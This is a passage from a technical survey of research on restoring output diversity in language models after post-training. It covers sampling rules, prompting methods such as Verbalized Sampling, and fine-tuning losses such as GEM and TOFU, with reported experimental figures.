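Programming tasks gave the clearest results because they didn't depend on a judge. Qwen3.5-9B was given 100 real software problems, and its fixes had to pass the projects' own tests. At a temperature of 1, it solved 33% to 37%, depending on the rule. At 2, it solved none with top-p or top-k, 16% with min-p, 50% with P-less and 51% with top-nσ. A single stray character can make a command unusable, so even rare bad tokens can make a long task fail. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, with similar results across the rules at a temperature of 1.5, probably because its design limits how far temperature can flatten its predictions.

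Roush and colleagues then tested whether bad tokens were the cause by truncating before applying temperature. This is the default order in llama.cpp, but common software such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM applies temperature first. With truncation first, min-p's average quality at a temperature of 3 was 4.6, the same as at 1, compared with 1.1 when temperature came first. Top-p recovered only partly, to 2.6, because on uncertain steps it keeps part of the tail even at a temperature of 1. In the example with two good tokens, truncating first would leave top-p with only those two at any temperature.

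The order also matters for the min-p dispute. In the first human study, the software truncated before applying temperature, so top-p still excluded most of the unlikely tokens. This may be why readers still gave top-p's stories 7.75 out of 10 for quality at a temperature of 2. It doesn't explain why they gave 6.83 to stories sampled without truncation at a temperature of 3, since Roush and colleagues found such text unreadable even at 2.

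The study measured quality and loops but not how much answers to the same prompt differed. The number of tokens kept suggests that the stable rules can add only limited variety, because they make high temperatures safe largely by limiting their effect. Top-nσ kept a median of one token per step, and temperature has no effect when only one token is allowed. P-less is even stricter at a temperature of 1. In the two-token example, it discards the good token because that token's probability, 0.38, is below the collision probability of 0.50.

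Repetition penalties also had a limited effect. Adding the DRY penalty, which discourages repeated phrases, reduced looping at a temperature of 1 from 95–100% to 27–38%, but quality scores changed by no more than 0.2 points. The researchers describe the resulting text as more varied but no better.

### Removing the most likely tokens

XTC, short for "exclude top choices", cuts the head of the distribution instead of the tail. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, describe how it works:

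1. Find every token with a probability of at least τ, for example 0.1.
2. If there are fewer than two, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, with probability ρ, remove all of them except the least likely one.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities, including those of the tail.

When the two good tokens have probabilities of 60% and 38%, XTC removes the first with probability ρ. If ρ is 1, the second token's probability rises from 38% to 95%, and the bad tokens' share rises from 2% to 5%. A ρ of about 0.19 would make the two good tokens equally likely. XTC does nothing when only one token reaches the threshold, so it can't help at a step where the most likely token has a probability of 99%.

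XTC with ρ = 1 and τ = 0.1 made Gemma 3 27B's stories more varied than sampling at temperature 1, both in word sequences and in embedding distance, on 24 creative prompts with eight samples each. Across four models, XTC raised distinct-2 by 11% to 15% and reduced the share of repeated three-word sequences within a text by 27% to 47%. Top-p at 0.95 reduced distinct-2, as expected of a rule that only removes unlikely tokens.

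Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o, found no significant difference in overall quality. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of texts, 150 crowd workers preferred XTC for creativity 62.3% of the time and rated its quality as equal or better in most comparisons. The workers saw one pair at a time, so they could judge whether a text was interesting but not whether the model would repeat itself on the next request.

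On prompts with checkable instructions, milder XTC settings that kept most of the gain in variety lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by no more than 1.7 percentage points. Raising the temperature enough to produce the same distinct-2 score lowered it by 8.8 points. This is evidence that XTC offers a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than temperature alone, at least for variety in word sequences. XTC's inventor is one of the paper's two lead researchers, so an independent test would be useful.

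### Borrowing variety from the base model

If post-training narrowed the distribution, the base model may still have the lost alternatives. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, combined the two models' predictions in a method they call conformative decoding. The software first applies top-p to the tuned model. It then scores each remaining token by a weighted average of its log-probabilities under the two models:

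score = γ × ln p_tuned + (1 − γ) × ln p_base

Suppose the tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, and the base model gives them 0.30 each. With γ = 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23. But if the tuned model gave the first token 0.96, a top-p limit of 0.95 would remove the second before the base model had any influence. The method therefore adds variety only when more than one of the tuned model's tokens remains after truncation. When the researchers combined the models before truncation, diversity increased more, but the text was often poor.

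One study first measured how much variety post-training had removed. Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Each story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models often failed to write stories without them. In all five cases, the tuned model's stories were less diverse in wording and meaning than the base model's. Using the chat format instead of asking for a continuation usually reduced diversity further.

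Two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, had checkpoints from each training stage. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, DPO more than SFT, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers had little effect. The Olmo 3 Think line, by contrast, lost most of its variety during SFT. The different human openings probably made all the stories more varied than repeated answers to one prompt would be.

Conformative decoding with γ = 0.5 significantly increased lexical and semantic diversity among outputs for the same prompt in four of the five models, although the researchers call the gains modest. Lexical diversity fell in the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because that model had lost the least variety during tuning and had less to recover.

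Quality held steady or rose slightly, according to a precision score that measures how many of a model's stories are close to human stories in an embedding space. The score doesn't measure how well a story is written, and nobody rated the stories. The paper says a higher γ would increase diversity, but its formula implies the opposite, since a higher γ gives the tuned model more weight. This doesn't affect the tests, which weighted the two models equally. Running two models takes more computing power, and the method needs access to the base model, which companies with closed models don't provide.

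### Effects on vocabulary and sentence length

Sampling settings can greatly change lexical diversity. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, selected 2,000 human texts from RAID, a collection for testing detectors of machine writing. They had Llama-3.2-3B write a version of each text under 37 settings. The table shows some of the results, including MTLD, which is roughly the number of words before a text becomes repetitive.

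| Source or setting | MTLD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 94.6 | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.2 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121.4 | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 612.5 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 69.8 | 10.4 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0001 | 93.5 | 17.4 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428.2 | 107.6 |

Eta sampling with a very low threshold came closest to the human MTLD. The scores at temperatures above 1 show that more lexical diversity isn't always better. At a temperature of 1.3, the MTLD was over 15,000 because text made of random words almost never repeats itself, and the researchers describe the higher-temperature outputs as nonsensical. They didn't use human ratings of quality. Matching the human average also doesn't mean that individual texts vary as much as human texts do.

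At a temperature of 0.7, the setting in the *New York Times* comparisons, MTLD was less than a third of its score at 1.0. Some of the sameness in those comparisons could come from the lower temperature, although their repetition penalties tend to raise MTLD.

Temperature affects other models much less. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measured lexical diversity in English and Czech texts generated at temperatures of 0 and 1, using the type-token ratio over windows of 100 words. Diversity was equal or higher at 1 in every case except DeepSeek's Czech texts. Several Anthropic models were close to human texts in lexical diversity at both temperatures. Since a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely token, their varied vocabulary comes from training, and sampling adds little to it.

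*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) combined many linguistic features into a few dimensions of style and found no systematic difference between temperatures of 0 and 1 in either English or Czech. Texts from the same model clustered together whatever the temperature. The comparison covered style, not quality. The result suggests that raising the temperature within the normal range won't fix prose that is too formal or too dense.

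Sentence length is the least tested property. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) comes closest to testing it, using 1,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A classifier separated human from machine text slightly less well as the temperature rose. Lexical diversity was its most useful feature at every temperature, while burstiness and document length became more useful at higher ones. These results don't show whether sentence lengths became more or less varied, and the test didn't measure quality.

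Dubois and colleagues' measures cover words, not sentences, so the best evidence on sentence length is indirect. Ju and colleagues found narrowing even at a temperature of 1.0, so a low temperature can't have caused it. These studies didn't test whether a higher temperature would reduce the narrowing without spoiling the text.

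## Tests of prompting for varied answers

Like changing the temperature, changing the prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, but a new prompt makes the model compute different next-token probabilities before temperature is applied. Prompting also works with closed models whose temperature users can't set. In tests, asking for several answers at once greatly increased variety, while more elaborate requests had smaller or less certain effects.

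### How Verbalized Sampling works

The method that *Verbalized Sampling* proposes has three steps:

1. Ask the model for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. Read the answers and their probabilities from the model's reply.
3. Draw one answer, either at random or according to the stated probabilities, or keep the whole set.

One variant asks the model to reason step by step first, and another asks for further sets in the same conversation.

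The researchers expect this to work because "different prompts collapse to different modes". They consider an extreme case in which training has left the model with only one reply to each prompt. A request for one joke then always returns the same joke. A request for five jokes always returns the same list, and picking from it at random gives each joke a 20% chance. A request for jokes with probabilities also returns a fixed list, but the jokes can be drawn with the stated probabilities. If the list were complete and its probabilities matched the base model's, the draws would reproduce the base model's distribution. Small errors in the stated probabilities would cause equally small errors in the resulting distribution.

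This proves that a suitable list could exist, but not that a tuned model would write one. A list of five jokes also can't represent a distribution over thousands of jokes.

### Creative writing, accuracy and safety

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For each of 100 poem, story and joke prompts, they collected 30 answers at a temperature of 0.7, either one per request or in lists of five. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. In a separate study, crowd workers rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

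| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: embedding distance | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.219 |
| Poems: human-rated variety | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: embedding distance | 0.222 | 0.296 | 0.347 |
| Stories: human-rated variety | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
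| Jokes: embedding distance | 0.300 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| Jokes: human-rated variety | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times comes from comparing the embedding distances in the first and last columns. The paper also reports a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores, which matches the poem ratings. Those ratings measure variety, not quality, and each task used only one model.

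Average quality changed little, but it fell in some cases. On poems, the basic method lowered quality by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 points for two larger ones. The larger models also gained more variety than the smaller ones. Having the models reason before answering raised the average embedding distance for poems to 0.258 and quality to 64.7.

The researchers also report that Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in one model family, Tulu 3 70B. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at about 15%. A similar diversity score doesn't mean that the trained model gives the same answers as the base model.

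When models were prompted for varied answers to 300 factual questions, their top-ranked answers were correct 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for ordinary prompts. Results varied by model. For Qwen3-235B, the chance that at least one of five answers was correct fell from 60% to 50%. Six models refused 97.5% of harmful requests when prompted for varied answers and 98.2% under ordinary prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

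Another experiment tested whether the extra variety was useful in training data. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition math problems with each method, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Average accuracy on three math tests was 26.1% with problems requested one at a time, 30.5% with plain lists and 32.7% with Verbalized Sampling. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the problems, Verbalized Sampling's advantage over plain lists shrank to 0.4 points.

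### How much of the gain comes from listing

Asking for a plain list accounted for 66% of the improvement in embedding distance for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Adding probabilities raised the distance by a further 6% to 20%, but on poems, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave slightly more varied answers with a plain list than with probabilities.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. They studied how to route each request to the model likely to give the best set of answers. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the maximum possible for a set of that size.

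The comparison used only Llama 8B and GPT-4o. With 200 answers to each of NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts, asking for all possible answers gave coverage of 26.1% for Llama and 24.8% for GPT-4o. Adding probabilities to that request lowered coverage to 23.8% and 19.6%. The original method put the request in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). There, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 24.6% to 25.5% for Llama and from 16.9% to 17.5% for GPT-4o. The placement of the request therefore affected coverage about as much as the probabilities did.

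The two studies used different measures, models and list prompts, so the second doesn't refute the first. Together they suggest that asking for a list of answers produces most of the gain in variety, and that any benefit from also asking for probabilities depends on the model and the wording.

### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often each answer occurs in the target distribution. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives five US states a combined probability of 80%, including 11% for South Dakota, and leaves 20% for the other 45 states.

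The researchers tested calibration by asking GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to list all 50 states with a probability for each. They compared these probabilities with each state's frequency in a large collection of web pages, which stood in for the models' training text. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.14 and 0.15 for the two models, compared with 0.44 for a plain list that gives every state equal weight. The stated probabilities therefore carried some information about how common each state is in web text. But the researchers call this a "toy task", and the plain list is better for a user who wants a random state, because that user needs equal weights rather than web frequencies.

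The creative-writing scores cover all 30 answers, however probable the model said each one was, so they don't test calibration. In simulated conversations about donating to charity, the researchers drew responses by stated probability. They compared the simulated donations with those of real people, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions match. It averaged 0.390 with ordinary prompts, 0.246 when software drew from five candidates by stated probability, and 0.198 when the model chose how many candidates to write and software picked one at random. Using the stated probabilities had no clear advantage, although the last two settings differed in more than how the software picked a candidate.

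Seven ways of defining the number, including "confidence" and "perplexity", also gave similar results overall. Asking for answers below a probability threshold, such as 0.01, generally increased variety. The threshold may work mainly as an instruction to give unusual answers, since the model can follow it without calculating probabilities accurately.

### Comparing lists with independent answers

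A model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context, but it can't do this across separate chats. Lists can therefore look varied even when the model writes the same list each time. When asked for one US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With Verbalized Sampling, which produced the 100 answers as five lists of 20, California appeared 5 times and the answers covered 20 states. If no list repeated a state, all five contained the same 20.

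Embedding distance can hide this repetition too. If a model wrote the same five jokes in six separate lists, 360 of the 435 pairs of answers would still contain two different jokes.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the answers are used. Someone brainstorming can use the whole list, but if many users each want one joke, software has to draw one from each list. In the example, two users would then get different jokes 80% of the time, which is an improvement, but every joke would still come from the same five. The model would also have to write five jokes for each one used.

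Listing can also make individual answers worse. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of a set of real user prompts, choosing at random among 18 models for each prompt. Requests for one answer produced an average of 13.7 distinct answers with a quality score of 4.9, while requests for all possible answers produced 27.8 with a score of 3.7. Answers later in a list tended to be of lower quality. On the handwritten prompts, listed answers were about a third as long as single answers.

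### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues, who disputed the two clusters in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested rewordings that still ask for one answer. They chose five rewordings in advance and tried them on 15 models and 12 metaphor topics, collecting 50 answers for each combination. In one prompt, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to predict what most language models would write and then do something different.

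Each rewording produced more diverse answers than the original prompt, as measured by embeddings, in 80% to 92% of 108 comparisons. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective number of directions in which answers varied from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models combined. It also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers don't explain the increase.

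The evidence that ideas became more varied is weaker. When a language model labeled the main idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, but this increase could be due to chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be labeled fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers with no clear label rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes both results harder to interpret. The study did not establish whether the answers remained as good.

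### Using a random string

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, prompted the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. For a coin toss, the model might write "k7Q", add the characters' standard numerical codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243) and answer "tails" because the total is odd.

The characters don't have to be perfectly random. If each of three independent characters has an odd code 60% of the time, the sum of their codes is odd 50.4% of the time, and longer strings bring this closer to 50%. A second proof allows each character to depend on earlier ones, as long as none is too predictable and the model uses a suitable formula to turn the string into a choice.

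Five models had to simulate a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Without the string, GPT-4o scored the same as it would have by always answering "tails". The string reduced divergence from the target by 92% for GPT-4o and by 98% for DeepSeek-R1, which brought DeepSeek-R1 to about the level of a computer's random number generator.

The advantage was smaller on open-ended prompts. Misaki and Akiba tested DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench with eight answers per prompt. The ordinary prompt also asked for a diverse answer.

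| Method on the handwritten prompts | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Ordinary prompt, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Random string, temperature 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The random string produced the most distinct answers, but a temperature of 1.0 gave slightly higher utility, a score that combines variety with quality. On real user prompts, the string raised the number of distinct answers from 3.39 to 5.25 and utility from 4.08 to 4.86. That test did not include higher temperatures.

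Listing may contribute here too, since DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning usually listed possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative prompts, it more often filled in the parts of a template at random. Because each chat returns only one answer, the result doesn't depend on comparing items the model wrote side by side. The method is less reliable with models below about 8 billion parameters, which may get the calculation wrong, and it fails if a model relies on a predictable first character.

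### Effects on vocabulary and sentence length

None of these studies measured how much sentence length varied within an answer. *Verbalized Sampling* measured shared wording between answers using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in the same order. Overlap fell from 61.2 to 18.7 for GPT-4.1's jokes but barely changed for its poems (21.0 to 21.6), although the poems' embedding distance rose from 0.106 to 0.152.

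The charity conversations come closest to a test of style. The share of different words rose from 0.18 to about 0.27, compared with 0.42 for people. Reading difficulty rose slightly, from a US school grade of 5.1 to between 5.2 and 5.4, moving further from the human level of 3.6. The reading formula uses average sentence length, so it can't measure whether the rhythm became more varied.

### Whether changes at inference are enough

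Karouzos and colleagues concluded from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that changes at inference, when a trained model is running, can't solve diversity collapse on their own. Their main inference test was to suppress the models' written reasoning, which did not generally restore variety. They did not test prompts that ask for varied answers. *PRISM* (2026) cites their study for a more modest point, that training data and weights, not just decoding choices, can affect diversity. The prompting results are compatible with that point, but they are evidence that the collapse is not fixed once training ends.

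Jiang and colleagues also called for changes to training after min-p did not make answers much more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling rule is not evidence against other changes at inference, and that *Artificial Hivemind* did not show that any change to training would help.

Prompting still has limits. Even with Verbalized Sampling, Tulu's diversity score was about a third below the base model's. Dierking and colleagues found that training on deliberately one-sided data can damage a model's ability to follow a request for a different view, and a better prompt may not help such a model. People who only ask for a joke will also keep getting the usual one unless the developer changes the request for them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest doing this through system prompts or automatic rewriting, but they note that in an earlier benchmark, a system prompt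 asking for novelty was only marginally effective.

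## Tests of changes to supervised fine-tuning

Developers can also change supervised fine-tuning by choosing different example answers or replacing the loss function. In tests, both approaches have made the outputs of small and medium-sized models more varied, often with little drop in quality. Ordinary fine-tuning can do the same when its examples are varied enough.

### What the ordinary loss rewards

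SFT uses the same next-token loss as base training, so it also trains a model to match the proportions in its data. With enough data and training, the model should therefore reproduce the variety in its examples.

However, many fine-tuning datasets contain only one answer to each prompt. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked out how one training step changes the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example contains the third, the step changes their scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less likely, though "tea" would also be a good answer. Repeating the step on this example alone would push the probability of "coffee" toward 1.

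### Why limited data can cause either fault

Skobelev and colleagues investigated whether SFT inevitably causes mode collapse. They used the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model repeats itself more than the target does. If researchers train many models on separate samples of the same data, the average ratio is:

average ratio = 1 + ( variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y) ) / C

Here p(y) is the target probability of answer y, and C is the target's collision probability. The bias b(y) is the models' average probability for y minus p(y). The variance, summed over all answers, measures how much the models' probabilities differ between training runs.

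The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they can only raise the ratio. Suppose the target probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and two runs produce 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.4, 0.3. The average of the two runs matches the target, so there is no bias. But their collision probabilities average 0.44, compared with the target's 0.38, so the ratio is 1.16.

The last sum, the alignment term, can be positive or negative. A model that always gives the three answers equal probability has a squared bias of 0.047 and an alignment term of −0.093. Its ratio is 0.88, so its answers are too varied.

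Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

| C_model − C_target | ≤ √KL

The KL divergence here runs from the target to the model and equals the model's expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss. The proof compares the model's and the target's distributions over pairs of independent answers. The two collision probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between these distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The KL divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence for single answers.

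The bound can be informative for short answers. A KL divergence of 0.01 means the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so at 0.01 per token it reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the bound then allows any possible difference.

### Experiments with human answers

Skobelev and colleagues first trained 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the least data and too concentrated at most larger sample sizes. Models that started with a strong preference for a few common tokens had an average ratio of about 4.5 with 500 training sequences, mainly because of variance between runs.

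They then fine-tuned four models of up to 4 billion parameters on three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one option from a list. The table shows median collision ratios before fine-tuning.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
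| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

With the full training data, every median was between 0.99 and 1.02. Small amounts of data could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to that level on the GSS, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early on before returning to 1. With versions saved by early stopping, all 12 combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level beyond about 3,000 examples.

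A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the distributions match, so the researchers also compared them directly. The median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The models had therefore learned much of the human distribution, not just how spread out it was.

The final experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the programs' structures. This table includes only problems they could score both before and after fine-tuning.

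| Models | Median ratios before | Median ratios after |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemma models | 1.04 and 1.64 | 0.97 and 0.97 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.74 and 0.84 | 0.92 and 1.00 |

The Qwen figures are less certain because the score covers only programs that Python can parse. Python could parse 13.5% of one Qwen model's programs before fine-tuning and 89.7% afterward. The score also doesn't measure whether a program solves the problem.

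These experiments show that SFT can correct mode collapse when developers have many human answers to each question. They didn't test whether the correction carries over to new questions, since the training data included other people's answers to the same survey questions and programming problems. They also didn't test long prose, sentence length or large assistants.

### Why more data can also narrow a model

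Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that more supervised fine-tuning data made stories less varied. This is compatible with the result from Skobelev and colleagues because the training targets differed. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many people, while Springer and colleagues used a standard instruction dataset that they consider narrower than the base model's training text.

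A controlled test by Springer and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. Under ordinary SFT, fewer topics in the data led to fewer topics in the output. The Olmo 3 results are also consistent with this, since SFT on answers from only two models greatly reduced variety.

### Unlikelihood training

Researchers were changing the loss to reduce repetition before chat assistants became common. In 2019, a small language model that always chose the most likely token repeated 43% of its word sequences, compared with 0.5% in human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for tokens that had already appeared:

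loss = −ln p(correct token) − α Σ ln( 1 − p(c) )

The sum covers every earlier token c except the correct one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A second version penalizes repeated sequences in text the model generated. Both versions made text less repetitive without worsening perplexity. Human evaluators preferred the new method's output to top-p samples from the ordinary model.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the token-level penalty can make irrelevant tokens more likely. In Welleck and colleagues' equations, when α = 1 and the one penalized token has a probability above 0.5, a training step raises the score of every other token, including unsuitable ones. The tests measured repetition and vocabulary, but not whether the model would write something different when given the same prompt again.

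### GEM

Li and colleagues designed Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM) to protect alternatives that the model already knows. Its loss is:

loss = −ln p(correct token) + Σ q(y) ln p(y)

The distribution q is a sharpened copy of the model's own predictions. The method raises each probability to the power 1/β, with β = 0.7, rescales the results to sum to 1 and treats q as fixed during the step. Each token's score then falls in proportion to q instead of p, which lowers the strongest competitor's score more and those of rare alternatives less. In the example with four tokens, the score of the most likely one falls by 0.46 instead of 0.40, and that of the least likely one falls by 0.06 instead of 0.10.

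At its optimum, GEM produces a flatter version of the training data's distribution, with each probability raised to the power β. Data proportions of 50%, 30% and 20% would become 45%, 31% and 24%. This compensates for narrow data but would make a model too varied if the data already had the right spread.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proves that GEM is equivalent to applying a temperature inside the ordinary loss. A perfectly trained GEM model would match an ordinary one sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Real fine-tuning stops before training is perfect, so the two can differ in practice.

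Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with both losses. GEM raised the entropy of the model's predictions from 0.42 to 0.76 and reduced the overlap in wording between answers, measured with self-BLEU. Single answers scored about the same with either loss (24.9 against 24.5 for chat and 32.6 against 32.7 for code), but the share of coding problems solved at least once in 100 tries rose from 75.5% to 82.5% with GEM.

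### Training for coverage

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, start from the limits of temperature. They separate precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible under the target, from recall, the share of the target that the model covers. One version of recall gives full credit for an answer only if the model's probability is at least λ times the target's:

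recall = Σ min( p_target(y), p_model(y) / λ )

If the target probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model's are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and λ is 0.5, recall is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. Random text raises many diversity scores, but not recall. In their analysis, raising the temperature often increases recall at first, then reduces it as unsuitable tokens take up more of the probability. They therefore propose training for recall and lowering the temperature afterwards if precision matters more.

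Their λ-PR loss multiplies the ordinary loss for each token by a weight. Apart from a factor for the token's position, the weight is:

w = p / ( α + (1 − α) p ) if p ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The cutoff δ stops training on tokens that the model already predicts confidently, which leaves some probability for alternatives. The fraction gives less weight to very unlikely tokens, which may be errors in the data. Verine and colleagues report that their losses improved recall in most experiments and could give a better trade-off than ordinary training with a higher temperature. Recall measures coverage of the reference texts, so it doesn't measure sentence length or vocabulary separately.

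### TOFU

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety in SFT to two causes: the model neglects rare patterns in the new data and forgets what it learned in base training. Their tempered focal loss (TOFU) combines GEM's protection against forgetting with focal loss, an older method that gives less weight to examples a model already handles well:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

TOFU loss = −g(p) × β ln p_β

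g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

Here p is the correct token's probability, and p_β is its probability after GEM's sharpening. The weight g(p) stays fixed during each step. With γ = 2, the weight is 1.22 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 0.03 for one with a probability of 0.9, so training concentrates on correct tokens that the model still considers unlikely.

The researchers fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The table shows averages across the models, first for self-BLEU (lower means more varied outputs) and then for quality, which a model judge scored out of 5.

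| Model or loss | Short stories | Small prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9, 3.4 | 16.1, 3.6 |
| Ordinary loss | 23.4, 4.6 | 43.6, 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7, 4.5 | 27.8, 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2, 4.4 | 25.9, 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0, 4.4 | 20.9, 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1, 2.8 | 3.3, 2.2 |

TOFU recovered much of the lost variety in wording with a small drop in quality. It also gave the largest number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which groups answers by meaning. The λ-PR models were the most varied, but their quality was lower than before fine-tuning. That comparison may be unfair to λ-PR, because the researchers used its published settings but tuned TOFU's themselves. The main tests also omit an obvious alternative, training with the ordinary loss and raising the temperature.

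In math, models trained with TOFU were more likely to find a correct answer over repeated attempts, but their individual attempts could be much less accurate. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems, the share solved at least once rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. The researchers describe success rates as stagnant or slightly lower, which understates this drop.

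### SED-SFT

Variety is harmful at some points in an answer. A math solution can begin in several ways, but after "5 × 3 =" only one continuation is correct. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, therefore encourage alternatives only where the model is uncertain:

loss = −ln p + M × (p − 1/2)²

M is 1 when the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The added term is smallest when the correct token's probability, p, is 0.5, but the combined loss keeps falling until p reaches 1. Above 0.5, the term only reduces how strongly training raises p.

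On competition math problems, self-BLEU for Llama 3.2 3B was 35.6 with SED-SFT, 38.5 with GEM and 43.1 with the ordinary loss. The researchers didn't measure how much the answers varied in meaning. Across eight math tests, SED-SFT's average accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary loss's after fine-tuning (22.0% against 22.3%) but higher after later reinforcement learning (37.7% against 35.7%). This two-point gain came from applying the penalty to the least certain 30% of tokens, and it almost disappeared at 20% or 50%.

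### Choosing the content before writing

Springer and colleagues keep the ordinary loss but change the training text. Their method separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it:

1. During base training, another model adds short tags before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
2. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and an answer. The loss ignores the tags, so the model learns to write an answer that fits them without learning which tags are common in the SFT data.
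3. In use, the model writes tags first and then an answer that follows them. Software hides the tags from the user.

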